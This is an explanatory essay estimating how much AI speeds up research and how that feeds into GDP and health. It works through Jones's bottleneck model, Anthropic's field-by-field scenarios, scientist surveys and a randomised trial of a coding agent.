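# From AI-Accelerated Research to Economic Growth and Better Health: How to Estimate the Gains and Bound Them

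## The question and the economic terms it needs

Research and development (R&D) is the main source of long-run growth in living standards, and artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the work that researchers used to do. If AI speeds up research, incomes and health should improve faster, though economists disagree about how much.

Since 1870, real income per person in the United States has risen 18- to 20-fold and life expectancy at birth has risen by about 35 years, according to Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones (2026) in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk hosted by the San Francisco Fed. Jones attributes these gains far more to new ways of doing things than to doing more of the same. For example, the trip from Illinois to California took five or six months by covered wagon and takes less than five hours by jet.

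Forecasts of how much AI will add to technological progress and economic growth vary widely. In one scenario from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI research effort keeps growing rapidly for a decade after it first matches human effort, and technology ends the decade about fifty times as productive as it began. That is more than 300 years of progress at the ordinary pace. By contrast, Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) presents the argument of Charles Jones of Stanford that even very rapid progress in AI will add only modestly to total growth in the medium term. Jones expects AI to become far more capable, but he is cautious about growth because it also depends on everything else an economy needs.

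Suppose a laboratory with $10 million a year to spend adopts AI tools and now gets twice as much research out of every dollar. Its research speed-up, written η, is then 2. We cannot tell from η alone how much richer and healthier the country will be ten years later, because several steps separate the laboratory from the people who might benefit.

### The chain from the laboratory to income and health

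Research consists of tasks such as reading earlier work, designing an experiment, running it and analysing the data. AI speeds up some of these tasks, so the laboratory produces more findings. Each finding must still be developed into a usable technology. GNoME, a system built by Google DeepMind, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as scientists already knew, but someone still has to make each one, test it and find a use for it. Firms must then adopt the result, which can mean new equipment and retrained staff, before it shows up in gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all final goods and services a country produces in a year. GDP counts only final goods and services to avoid double counting. When a baker turns $1 of flour into a $3 loaf, GDP rises by $3, not $4.

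An example with invented numbers shows how much the chain can shrink a speed-up. Suppose research becomes twice as fast (η = 2) in every laboratory that serves one industry. Research had been raising the industry's productivity by 1% a year and now raises it by 2%. New products take three years to reach the market, so only seven of the ten years count, and the best available methods become about 7% more productive than they would have been without the speed-up. Half the industry adopts them, for an average gain of 3.6%. If the industry makes up 5% of the economy, GDP is about 0.18% higher in year ten. None of these assumptions is especially pessimistic, though a speed-up across many industries would raise GDP by more.

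The health estimate goes from research to treatments, then to the patients who receive them, and then to the years of life those patients gain. Suppose faster research brings two extra treatments into use within the decade. Each treatment suits 50,000 patients a year, 40% of them receive it, and each recipient gains half a year of life. The country then gains 20,000 years of life for every year the treatments stay in use. None of these quantities appears in the GDP calculation, which is one reason to do the two calculations separately.

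### Measuring output and technology

Statisticians usually report real GDP, which is adjusted for changes in prices. It grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Swings of that size would hide an effect of 0.18%.

Total factor productivity (TFP) comes closer to measuring what research changes. It is output per combined unit of labour and capital, so it captures the part of growth that more workers and machines do not explain. In 2025, output in the US private nonfarm business sector rose 2.6%, combined inputs rose 1.7%, and TFP rose 0.8% (the figures are rounded), according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). TFP is an imperfect measure of technology because it also reflects economies of scale and the movement of resources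 to better uses. The Bureau's measure also covers only private business, so it would not change if a non-profit hospital found a way to treat twice as many patients with the same staff.

An idea production function links research to technology. It is an equation that gives the rate of technical progress from the research going in and the level technology has already reached. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses this version:

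Ȧ/A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology and Ȧ/A its growth rate. S is the number of researchers, and α is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent λ governs how much additional researchers contribute; below 1, doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent β is the fishing-out parameter, which sets how quickly progress gets harder as technology advances. (Benjamin Jones writes the same effect with φ, and β equals 1 − φ.)

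Suppose λ and β both equal 1 and technology grows by 1% a year. AI then makes every researcher twice as productive, and growth jumps to 2%. If nothing else changes, technology has doubled after fifty years and growth is back down to 1%.

Economists distinguish a level effect, which makes income permanently higher by a fixed percentage, from a growth effect, which makes income grow faster permanently. An economy with an income of 100 that grows by 2% a year reaches 122 after ten years. Either a 5% level effect or a growth effect that raises the rate to 2.5% would bring that to 128, so economists could not tell the two apart from ten years of data, even if the data were perfect. After fifty years, income would be 283 with the level effect and 344 with the growth effect.

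Small differences in annual growth compound into large differences in living standards over long periods. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, compares annual growth of 1.8%, roughly the pace since the Industrial Revolution, with 2.6%. After 150 years, living standards would be about fifteen times higher at the slower rate and almost fifty times higher at the faster one.

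It is doubtful that any technology has had a growth effect. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year on average for 150 years, and electricity, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived without visibly changing the trend. Conversable Economist suggests that the country may have needed all those inventions just to keep growth at 2%. If AI is the next such invention, it could contribute to growth without visibly changing the rate, because its contribution should be measured against the slower growth that would have happened without it.

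### Bottlenecks and substitution

A bottleneck is a task that stays slow and holds back the whole project because the other tasks cannot replace it. If a project takes six months of design followed by six months of testing, and AI makes the design instantaneous, the project takes six months instead of twelve. η is then 2, and no further improvement in the design software can raise it. Benjamin Jones makes the same point about cancer research in his 2026 talk. If half the tasks became infinitely productive, and were averaged with the rest in the way his evidence suggests is right for science, progress would only double.

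The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. With σ = 0.5, a 10% fall in the price of computing relative to bench work leads a laboratory to use about 5% more computing per unit of bench work. Because the price fell by more than the quantity rose, computing takes a smaller share of the budget. Any σ below 1 has this effect and produces bottlenecks. In Benjamin Jones's model, σ equals 1/(1 − θ), where θ is his bottleneck parameter, so θ = −1 corresponds to σ = 0.5.

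Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links" and apply the idea to the whole economy. If an economy had unlimited amounts of everything except one essential task, its output would equal the output of that task. If only software became free and unlimited, GDP would rise by about 2%, which is roughly software's share of US spending.

The history of computing is the usual evidence for strong bottlenecks. According to Benjamin Jones, calculations per dollar rose by a factor of about 10^17 over five decades, while TFP rose by a factor of about three. His TFP figure looks too high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that TFP in private nonfarm business has grown by 0.9% a year since 1987, which would compound to a factor of about 1.6 over fifty years. Output per hour grew by 2.0% a year, which would give 2.7. The lower TFP figure strengthens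 his argument, but the comparison can't show how much of the shortfall is due to bottlenecks and how much is due to computers having been useless for many tasks until recently.

Bottlenecks can also act twice, because slow tasks hold back a field of research and slow fields then hold back the economy. Benjamin Jones calls this the "double bottleneck". If half of an economy's sectors double their productivity and the other half don't improve, an ordinary average gives a gain of 50%. The harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the less productive sectors and corresponds to σ = 0.5, gives 33%. Spending also shifts towards the sectors that improve more slowly, which is known as the Baumol effect. Aghion, Jones and Jones conclude from this effect, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, that what is "essential and yet hard to improve" may constrain growth more than what an economy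 does well.

### Partial and general equilibrium

The calculations so far changed one activity and held wages, prices and budgets in the rest of the economy fixed, which economists call partial equilibrium analysis. In general equilibrium analysis, all of these adjust together. Macmillan's *General Equilibrium Effects in Action*, part of an economics textbook, illustrates the difference with a government rule that requires more renewable fuel and so increases demand for corn. A partial analysis covers only the new price and quantity of corn. A general analysis also includes the resulting changes in the wheat market and in the cost of wheat's inputs, which in turn affect corn.

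Laboratories face the same kind of feedback. Wages make up about two-thirds of R&D spending. Suppose AI makes research so rewarding that every laboratory tries to hire, and researchers' pay rises by 20%. The inputs that used to cost our laboratory $10 million now cost $11.3 million. On an unchanged budget, it can buy 12% less of everything, so its η drops from 2 to about 1.76. But higher returns may also attract bigger research budgets, and a richer economy can pay for more research.

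Benjamin Jones's 2025 paper is a partial analysis by design. He works out how a research team, company or public institute with a given budget should divide it between people and machines to get the most progress per dollar, taking wages and the price of capital as given. He leaves open what counts as progress, which could be the structure of one protein, a drug for one cancer, national longevity or economy-wide TFP. To get from his result to national income, one has to add the remaining links between that progress and income.

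He justifies fixed prices by noting that R&D makes up only about 3% of the economy. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) supports that figure. It puts business-funded R&D at 2.54% of US GDP in 2024 and federally funded R&D at 0.63%, and other funders add a little more. A sector of that size can't much affect the general level of wages or the cost of capital. The argument is weaker for specialists. Laboratories employ a large share of the people who can do advanced structural biology, so a rush to hire them could raise their pay sharply while average wages hardly moved.

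Jones gives a second reason, which depends on his model's results. If bottlenecks are strong, AI speeds up research only moderately, the rest of the economy changes little, and the partial analysis is close to right. If AI overcomes the bottlenecks, research accelerates enormously, and wages, investment and spending must all change. This reasoning has a gap, which he partly acknowledges, because AI may also transform many other sectors, and that would shift wages and capital costs even if bottlenecks still held research back.

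Researchers disagree about how likely AI is to break through. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) argues that faster growth requires automating "the vast majority of the weak links", which puts the large gains some way off. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can run away despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

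### Why health needs its own route

The same research equation can apply to a better battery and a better drug, but the steps after the research differ. A software company can release a new program on the day it works, while a drug company must first run trials in people and win a regulator's approval. Better software does little to shorten the wait to see whether patients survive. Even before the trials, much of the work happens at the laboratory bench, so Benjamin Jones expects AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, to help drug discovery but not to make it nearly ten times faster.

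In a competitive industry, cheaper production soon lowers prices for buyers. But a company with a patented drug can charge far more than the drug costs to make. Some patients then go without it, so a treatment can exist for years before it has its full effect on health.

GDP is a poor measure of the result. When a retired man buys a $200 course of tablets and gains five healthy years, the purchase adds $200 to GDP, but the five years add nothing because nobody sells them. Conversable Economist raises the possibility that such gains will matter more for human well-being than anything AI does to growth, but does not estimate their size. To compare the two kinds of gain in a common unit, Benjamin Jones suggests weighting progress by its value. A productivity gain would be valued by the extra output it brings, and a health gain by the money value of a quality-adjusted life-year, which is a year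 of life marked down for illness or disability.

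## Estimating how much AI speeds up research in one field

The income and health calculations both start from η, so an error in η affects both. Benjamin Jones's 2025 paper offers a way to estimate η from factors that are in principle measurable within a field: which research tasks machines do, how well and how cheaply they do them, and how much the other tasks slow the work.

### How the model works

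Jones treats research as a large set of tasks. A task can be as broad as collecting the data or as narrow as running one type of regression. If r(j) is the amount of task j that a laboratory gets done, its total research output R is

R = [∫ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ), with θ < 0

The integral adds up all the tasks, whose combined weight is 1. The laboratory wants to improve some outcome Z, such as survival with one heart condition or the productivity of one factory process. Progress in Z is

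Ż = ζ · Z^φ · R

where ζ is a constant and φ captures the fishing-out effect (β = 1 − φ).

R is a kind of average, and θ determines which kind. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and the output of one rises to 100. The ordinary average (θ = 1) rises to 50.5, the geometric mean (θ = 0) to 10, and the harmonic mean (θ = −1) to only 1.98. The harmonic mean would stay below 2 however much that task's output rose.

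In the model, people can do every task and machines can do some of them. When a laboratory uses an amount x(j) of machinery on task j, its output is m(j) · x(j), where m(j) is the machinery's productivity at that task. When it uses an amount l(j) of labour, its output is H · l(j), where H is a person's productivity, which Jones assumes is the same at every task. Machines include centrifuges and telescopes as well as AI.

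A laboratory switches a task to a machine only if the machine gets more done per dollar. Suppose software sorts 400 cell images an hour for $2, and a technician sorts 60 an hour for $30. The software sorts 200 images per dollar and the technician sorts 2, so the laboratory switches to the software. If a robot prepares 50 samples an hour for $40 and a technician prepares 60 for $30, the laboratory keeps the technician, even though the robot can do the task.

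The laboratory divides a fixed budget D among the tasks to make R as large as possible. It should spend on each task in proportion to the task's unit cost raised to the power b, where b = θ/(θ − 1), which equals 1 − σ. With θ = −1, b is one half. If the unit cost of one task then falls to a hundredth of what it was, that task should get a tenth as much money as before relative to the other tasks, which still buys ten times as much of it relative to them. The laboratory spends the savings on the tasks that remain expensive.

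With the budget divided in this way, the growth rate of Z is

Ż/Z = ζ · Z^(φ−1) · D / [γ(μ/M)^b + (1 − γ)(w/H)^b]^(1/b)

The automation share γ is the fraction of tasks that machines do, and M is their average productivity at those tasks. A unit of machinery costs μ, and the wage is w. The expression in square brackets measures the cost of research, so η is high when AI lowers that cost a lot.

### What a field would have to measure

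The model requires estimates of γ, M and θ for the field. Jones suggests getting γ and M from AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems. PaperBench, for example, divides the task of replicating 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded parts, and reports how long people and AI systems took. The best system Jones cites from 2025 replicated 21% of the work. One could use such a figure for γ, but this one is out of date because AI has improved so quickly.

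Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions an AI gets right. This simple average suits exams better than research. An AI that got nine out of ten steps in a building's design right would score 90%, but the building might still fall down if the remaining error were serious. With θ at or below zero, a complete failure at any task reduces total output to zero. In practice, laboratories add checks to catch such failures, and those checks take extra work.

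Several of Jones's results need only the machine cost share, which is the share of the research budget spent on machines. This share already reflects both how many tasks machines do and how cheaply they do them. It can never exceed γ, and it falls as machines improve. If machines do half the tasks and account for a third of the budget, with θ = −1, they must be four times as cost-effective as people at those tasks.

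### Better machines at the same tasks

When machines become slightly more productive, the percentage gain in research progress equals the percentage gain in machine productivity multiplied by the machines' share of costs. Suppose machines take a third of a laboratory's budget and become 1% more productive. The laboratory can get the same machine work for 1% less, which saves a third of 1% of its budget. It spends the saving on more research, so progress speeds up by about a third of 1%.

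One cannot extend this rule to large improvements, because machines take a smaller share of the budget as they get better. If M rises by a multiple λ and the machine cost share starts at s, then

η = [1 − (1 − λ^(−b)) · s]^(−1/b)

With s = 1/3 and θ = −1, research progresses 1.7 times as fast if machines become ten times better, and 2.0 times as fast if they become a hundred times better. Unlimited machine intelligence would raise the speed to at most 2.25 times.

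This ceiling comes from two gains of equal size. When θ = −1, each task delays the research in proportion to what the laboratory spends on it, so human tasks account for two-thirds of the delay. If machine work becomes free and instantaneous, only those two-thirds remain, and research becomes 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can then move the third of its budget it spent on machines to human tasks, and get 1.5 times as much of them done. Together, the two gains make research 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast.

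AI does only some of the machine tasks. If it does half of them, and the centrifuges and particle accelerators stay as they are, the ceiling drops to (5/6)^(−2), or 1.44. On these assumptions, unlimited intelligence would speed up research by at most 44% unless AI also took over work that people do.

### More tasks for machines

Suppose AI advances so that people keep only a fraction ρ of their former tasks. With unlimited machine productivity, the ceiling becomes

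η = [ρ · (1 − s)]^(−1/b)

If AI takes over 25% of human research tasks, ρ is 0.75 and the ceiling is 4. If it takes over 90%, the ceiling is 225. The table also applies Jones's general formula to less extreme machines. It assumes θ = −1, a machine cost share of a third, and machines that already do half of all tasks.

| Human tasks AI takes over | Machines as good as now | 10 times better | 100 times better | Unlimited |
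|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | No limit |

Automation alone achieves little if the machines are mediocre. Automating every task in a laboratory with machines of today's average quality speeds up research only 2.25 times. The 225-fold speedup requires unlimited machines. With machines ten times better than today's, automating 90% of human tasks gives a 14-fold speedup.

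Jones calls AI "transformative" if it makes progress ten times as fast, because the Industrial Revolution raised economic growth 10- to 20-fold. With θ = −1, this requires AI to take over at least 53% of human research tasks, and at exactly 53% the machines would have to be infinitely good. At 60% they would have to be about a hundred times better than now, and at 80% about ten times better. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI researchers working at 10 to 100 times human speed. In Jones's model, they would not speed up a field tenfold if people still had to do more than about half of their present tasks away from the computer.

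These thresholds are optimistic about AI because they assume that every machine improves, including the centrifuges. Suppose again that AI does only half of the existing machine tasks, and that the other half, which accounted for a sixth of the original budget, stays with machines that don't improve. The ceiling with 90% automation then falls from 225 to 18, and a tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over 78% of human tasks instead of 53%. Such equipment matters little in pure mathematics but a great deal in drug development or particle physics.

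All of these figures describe the speed-up at the moment AI improves, before any fishing out reduces it.

### Evidence on the strength of bottlenecks

The ceilings are very sensitive to θ. With a machine cost share of a third and unlimited machine intelligence, progress rises by a factor of 1.8 if θ is −2, 2.25 if it is −1, 3.4 if it is −0.5 and about 86 if it is −0.1.

Jones relies mainly on a study that he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor published in 2019. They used a research production function of the same form, observed how its inputs varied and estimated the value of θ that fitted the results. They did this separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. θ was negative in every field, with a median of about −1.

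The inputs that varied in that study were people, not machines, as Jones says in a footnote, though he argues that the same analytic principles apply. If a project suffers when one team member is weak, colleagues could not easily make up for that person's work, but we can't infer from this how easily a laboratory could replace an experiment with a simulation, or redesign a project to need fewer experiments once simulation became nearly free. Jones proposes a better test, which is to vary how much AI and human effort goes into each task in a research benchmark and measure the effect on the outcome.

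Jones also gives some less direct arguments. Amdahl's law, which describes how much a computer system speeds up when only some of its parts get faster, uses a harmonic average, which corresponds to θ = −1. Many projects also fail if any critical step fails, which suggests that θ is no higher than zero. And some research tasks have already improved enormously without much effect on research as a whole. Jones's computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix for a regression, which would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists do not understand the economy thousands of times better.

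The matrix example is weaker evidence than it looks, because economists never spent much of their budget inverting matrices by hand. If the task had taken 1% of spending, making it free would have sped up economics by 2% with θ = −1 and by 12% with θ = −0.1. Nobody could tell from the history of economics which of these speedups had occurred.

Some researchers use a form with weaker bottlenecks. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power available for experiments. This is the θ = 0 case. Ten times as much research labour with the same compute gives 3.5 times the progress, and adding labour can raise progress without limit. With θ = −1 and the same weights, ten times the labour would give 2.0 times the progress,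 and no amount of labour could give more than 2.2 times. Yet a 10% increase in labour gives about 5% more progress under both forms. It will therefore be hard to tell from small changes which form is right, and the difference matters most for the large changes that nobody has observed.

A further objection is to the division of tasks between people and machines. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, model AI as a tool that helps scientists search through possible combinations without fully automating their work. They treat human judgement as essential for some tasks, particularly where data are sparse. In their model, the gains depend partly on how many scientists are expert users of AI, so η could differ between two laboratories with the same tasks and software.

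### Bronwyn Hall's comments

The machine cost share of a third is uncertain because it counts all spending except wages as machinery. Much of that spending is on buildings and materials, which AI can't obviously replace. If AI's tasks took a tenth of the budget rather than a third, unlimited intelligence at those tasks would make research 1.23 times as fast, instead of 2.25 times. The economist Bronwyn Hall examined how to measure R&D cost shares, and what they imply, in a companion discussion of Jones's paper.

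Hall's other main point, as Jones reports it, is that people still perform a large share of the important tasks in particle physics, even though computing has radically improved some of the key ones. One reason is that new tools can create new human tasks, such as deciding what to look for in the larger mass of data and checking what the software finds.

This makes the automation share harder to forecast than a list of today's tasks would suggest. Suppose AI takes over half of what researchers now do, but the extra checking and planning brings human work back up to 70% of what it was. The ceiling with θ = −1 then falls from 9 to 4.6. Something like this may already be happening. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports that scientists in a Google survey described more untested hypotheses and a substantial need to verify AI's output.

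### Measuring tasks across 34 fields

In November 2026 Jones and several colleagues used this approach to make numerical estimates for a wide range of fields. Anthropic published their paper, *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), under the heading "How scientists use Claude". Its lead authors are Johannes Hermle, Jones and Lukas Althoff. Anthropic makes Claude, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

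The researchers combined records of how scientists use Claude with a survey of 528 researchers and an economic model. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026) describes the method in detail, in Korean. The main sample has 207,049 research sessions from individual subscribers between August 2 and September 30, 2026, with 128,914 in Claude's general interfaces and 78,135 in Claude Code, its programming tool. A language model labelled each session by field and task, and the team analysed only these labels to protect privacy.

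The labels come from SciNet, a list of research tasks that Althoff built with Cristian Alamos. It divides science into 34 fields and 318 subfields, which contain 7,262 tasks and 90,583 steps. A language model generated the list in the style of the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations, and its creators checked it against thousands of papers and a collection of laboratory protocols. SciNet also includes an estimate of how much time researchers spend on each task in a year.

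The labelling is good enough for broad comparisons but not for individual tasks. In a test on 5,000 artificial transcripts, the classifier labelled the field correctly 83% of the time and the task 69%. Task accuracy fell to 64% when the team excluded transcripts that contained the label's own wording. Keeping only the sessions labelled with high confidence changed the study's main correlations by at most 0.04.

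Scientists used Claude most for analysing data and writing. Data analysis takes 27.6% of research time and made up 33.7% of sessions in Claude and 48.1% in Claude Code. Writing and communication take 16.0% of the time and made up 32.0% of Claude sessions. Scientists used AI much less for data gathering and for ideas and hypotheses, which the surveyed researchers considered the most important activities. Data gathering takes 28.6% of the time but made up only about 12% of sessions in each product. Ideas and hypotheses take 7.1% of the time and made up 4.2% of sessions in Claude and 2.1% in Claude Code.

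Use also varied a lot between fields. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but produced 32.7% of the Claude Code sessions, while chemists and medical researchers accounted for a smaller share of Claude use than of researchers.

The team then scored how well AI could do each task, using a method like chess ratings, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news report. A language model judged which of two research steps AI could do better, and many such comparisons produced a ranking. Tasks in the top fifth, such as plotting data and running statistical tests, appeared in Claude sessions about twice as often as their share of research time would predict, and in Claude Code four times as often. Scientists hardly used AI for the bottom fifth, which includes purifying mixtures in a laboratory. Scores were higher for tasks that suit reinforcement learning,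 in which an AI improves by trial and error with feedback (a correlation of 0.78), and lower for physical tasks (−0.57).

The match between usage and the ranking is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that AI does the highly ranked tasks well. Scientists may be trying AI on the same tasks that a language model would rate as suited to AI.

### Scenarios for each field

The researchers used these scores to calculate how much research a fixed budget could produce under different assumptions. They present the results as scenarios, not forecasts.

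In the scenario with current capabilities, every researcher adopts AI. The team converted the survey's five levels of AI involvement, from none to full automation, into AI taking over 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the human hours a task needs. They assigned each task a level based on its capability score and found that AI could take over 27% to 52% of the research hours in a new project, with a median of 38%. 新智元 converts the median into almost two days of a five-day week, but that is a mistake because, by SciNet's estimates, teaching, reviewing and other non-research duties take up 63.4% of researchers' time. Saving 38% of the remaining time would free about 14% of the week, or less than a day.

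In two more ambitious scenarios, AI does 75% and 100% of non-physical work. The table shows how many times as much research the same budget would produce in three fields.

| Field | Current capabilities, full adoption | 75% of non-physical work | All non-physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 1.96 | About 8 | 15–16 |
| Statistics | 2.02 | About 7 | 15–16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 | 2–3 | 3–4 |

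Biology and materials science resemble chemistry because physical work takes up roughly 40% of research hours in all three. The arts involve little physical work, but they gain only 1.35 times with current capabilities because AI scores poorly on interpretation and qualitative judgement. If AI could do all non-physical work, the arts would gain 15 to 16 times, as would statistics.

The cost of AI explains why the estimated speedup in so many fields stops at about 16 times. The team assumed that a researcher costs $95 an hour, an AI agent costs $30 an hour, and the agent needs 0.2 hours to do an hour of human work. Research that costs $95 from a person therefore costs $6 from AI, so a field that hands all its research to AI can buy about 16 times as much for the same money.

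The same assumptions explain the gains with current capabilities. If AI takes over 52% of the hours in every task, the cost of a unit of research falls to 0.48 + 0.52 × (6/95), or 51% of what it was, and a fixed budget buys 1.95 times as much. If AI takes over 27% of the hours, the same budget buys 1.34 times as much. These results are close to the figures for computer science and the arts, respectively. The factor of 8 for computer science is harder to reconcile with the description of its scenario, since handing over exactly 75% of every task would give about 3.4. Presumably many tasks in that field count as fully automated.

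For chemistry, we can use Jones's formula with θ = −1. If 40% of the work stays physical and AI does the rest at a sixteenth of the cost, research output rises to 3.3 times its original level, which is within the study's range. Halving the price of AI would raise this multiple from about 16 to 32 in statistics, but only from 3.3 to 3.9 in chemistry. Even if AI were free, the multiple in chemistry could not exceed 6.25 until someone automated the laboratory work.

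The largest weakness in these multiples is that the model does not fully count spending on equipment and materials, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) points out. The model also leaves out much of the difference between good and bad hypotheses. Suppose equipment and materials take a third of the budget, in line with the national figures, and AI makes them neither cheaper nor more productive. With θ = −1, the multiple for a fully automated field then falls from 16 to 4.0. Equipment spending matters in computer science too, because the field has large computing bills.

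The survey is a weak check on the more ambitious scenarios. About 40% of respondents expected AI to carry out whole research projects independently by 2030 and about 64% by 2035, while 16% thought it never would. Radar Digital notes that most respondents worked in the life and health sciences and already knew AI well, so they do not represent all scientists.

### A worked estimate for a chemistry laboratory

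Take a chemistry laboratory with $10 million a year, of which $6.7 million pays for researchers and $3.3 million for equipment and materials. The scenario with current capabilities gives a multiple of 1.41 for the researchers' work. To include the other third of the budget, with θ = −1, we weight the two parts by their cost shares:

η = [1/3 + (2/3) × 1.41^(−1/2)]^(−2) ≈ 1.25

So AI makes this laboratory's research about 25% faster rather than 41%. If AI did all of the non-physical work, the multiple for the researchers' part would be 3.3 and η would be about 2.0. With weaker bottlenecks (θ = −0.5), the estimate for current capabilities is still about 1.25. The equipment budget therefore affects the estimate of what AI can do in chemistry now much more than θ does.

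The field's speedup also depends on adoption. The 1.25 figure is for a laboratory that uses AI for everything AI can already help with. If laboratories with half of the field's budget did so and the others carried on as before, the field would speed up by about 12%.

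## Checking the estimate against measured research output

The estimate of 1.25 for a chemistry laboratory came from a model. Nearly half of the scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed for Google now use AI every day, so we can also look at how much more research scientists produce with it. The answer depends on what we count:

1. time saved on individual tasks
2. projects started
3. papers or products finished
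4. discoveries that hold up
5. technology in use

These measures range from time saved to technology in use. η is a rate of progress, so it is closer to technology in use, but most of the evidence is about time saved.

Gains usually shrink between individual tasks and finished papers, and again between papers and sound findings. Suppose a paper takes 100 days of work, including 30 days of coding, and AI cuts the coding to 10 days. Coding is now three times as fast, but the paper still takes 80 days, so a researcher finishes 25% more papers. If half of the old papers held up and only a third of the extra ones do, the number of sound findings rises by 17%. Gains could also grow between stages, for example if AI helped researchers drop bad ideas before spending a year on them.

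### Hours saved and hypotheses waiting

The scientists in the Google survey reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. Someone who used to need 45 hours for a week's work would now need 38, and could get 18% more done in the same 45 hours.

Respondents to an OpenAI survey gave a much higher figure. They thought AI made them about 1.9 times as efficient at work of the same quality, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The two results are compatible if the OpenAI figure applies only to tasks for which people use AI. Doing 15 hours' worth of such tasks 1.9 times as fast saves about seven hours.

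Both figures are people's own estimates. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts the OpenAI figure because people, especially AI enthusiasts, judge their own productivity badly. The 251 respondents had all joined a programme that gave them free access to ChatGPT. About 45% of them said they had to spend time checking or correcting its answers, which limited its value.

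OpenAI also asked respondents to imagine a discovery that would take ten years without AI. About half expected it three to six years sooner, which would mean an η between 1.4 and 2.5. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that the survey measures expectations, not any speed-up that has already happened.

Scientists' messages to AI are better evidence of what they do with it. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication 27%. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request called for more expertise. About two-thirds of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. They asked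 it to propose a research question in 23% of their messages about ideas, and in most of the others they asked for help with their own question or idea.

If ideas become easier to produce but not to test, untested ideas pile up. In the Google survey, nearly half of the 637 American and British researchers reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Gamble 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*). Suppose a laboratory used to produce and test ten hypotheses a month, and with AI it produces fifteen but can still test only ten. After a year it has 60 untested hypotheses and the same number of results as before. The extra ideas still help if the laboratory can tell which ten are the most promising. However, the researchers also reported shifting towards safer questions, so they may not be using the wider choice to take on more ambitious ones.

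### A randomised trial with 400 social scientists

None of these surveys can measure what the same scientists would have produced without AI. Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers tested this in a randomised trial of Claude Code, reported in Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026).

Starting in March 2026, a research team recruited 1,208 quantitative social scientists at universities in the United States and Canada. Of these, 248 already used coding agents, AI tools that write and run code by themselves, and the team followed them separately. It randomly assigned the other 960 by department, so that everyone in a department was in the same group. The 400 people in the treatment group received a tutorial and two months of free access to Claude Code, worth about $200, and the other 560 were the control group. The team registered its outcome measures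 in advance and surveyed everyone again after three and six months. About 80% of each group answered the last survey. These details come from a Korean news report, *클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다* (송, 2026).

After six months, the researchers with free access reported starting 14% more empirical projects than the control group. Their combined total of working papers, journal submissions and resubmissions was 3.5% higher, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −6.4% to +14.5%, so the true effect could be zero. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the papers, and the grades showed no clear difference in quality between the groups.

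The confidence interval includes 14%, so papers may have increased as much as projects did. The trial therefore doesn't show that the gain was lost between project and paper. Six months is also too short for many of the extra projects to have reached a journal, and some of them may still become papers.

The difference in AI use between the groups was also modest. By the end, 46% of the researchers with free access used coding agents regularly, compared with 27% of the control group. SciNet estimates that data analysis takes 27.6% of research time, and OpenAI's respondents believed that AI made coding roughly three times as fast. If AI makes data analysis three times as fast, then with θ = −1 each regular user would produce 28% more research, but the group with free access would produce only 5% more than the control group. A trial of this size could not distinguish that difference from zero.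 Even if regular use doubled a researcher's output, the gap between the groups would be only 15%, just outside the confidence interval. These figures ignore the free months, when the difference in use was presumably larger. The trial is therefore fairly weak evidence against a doubling and no evidence against an η of 1.25.

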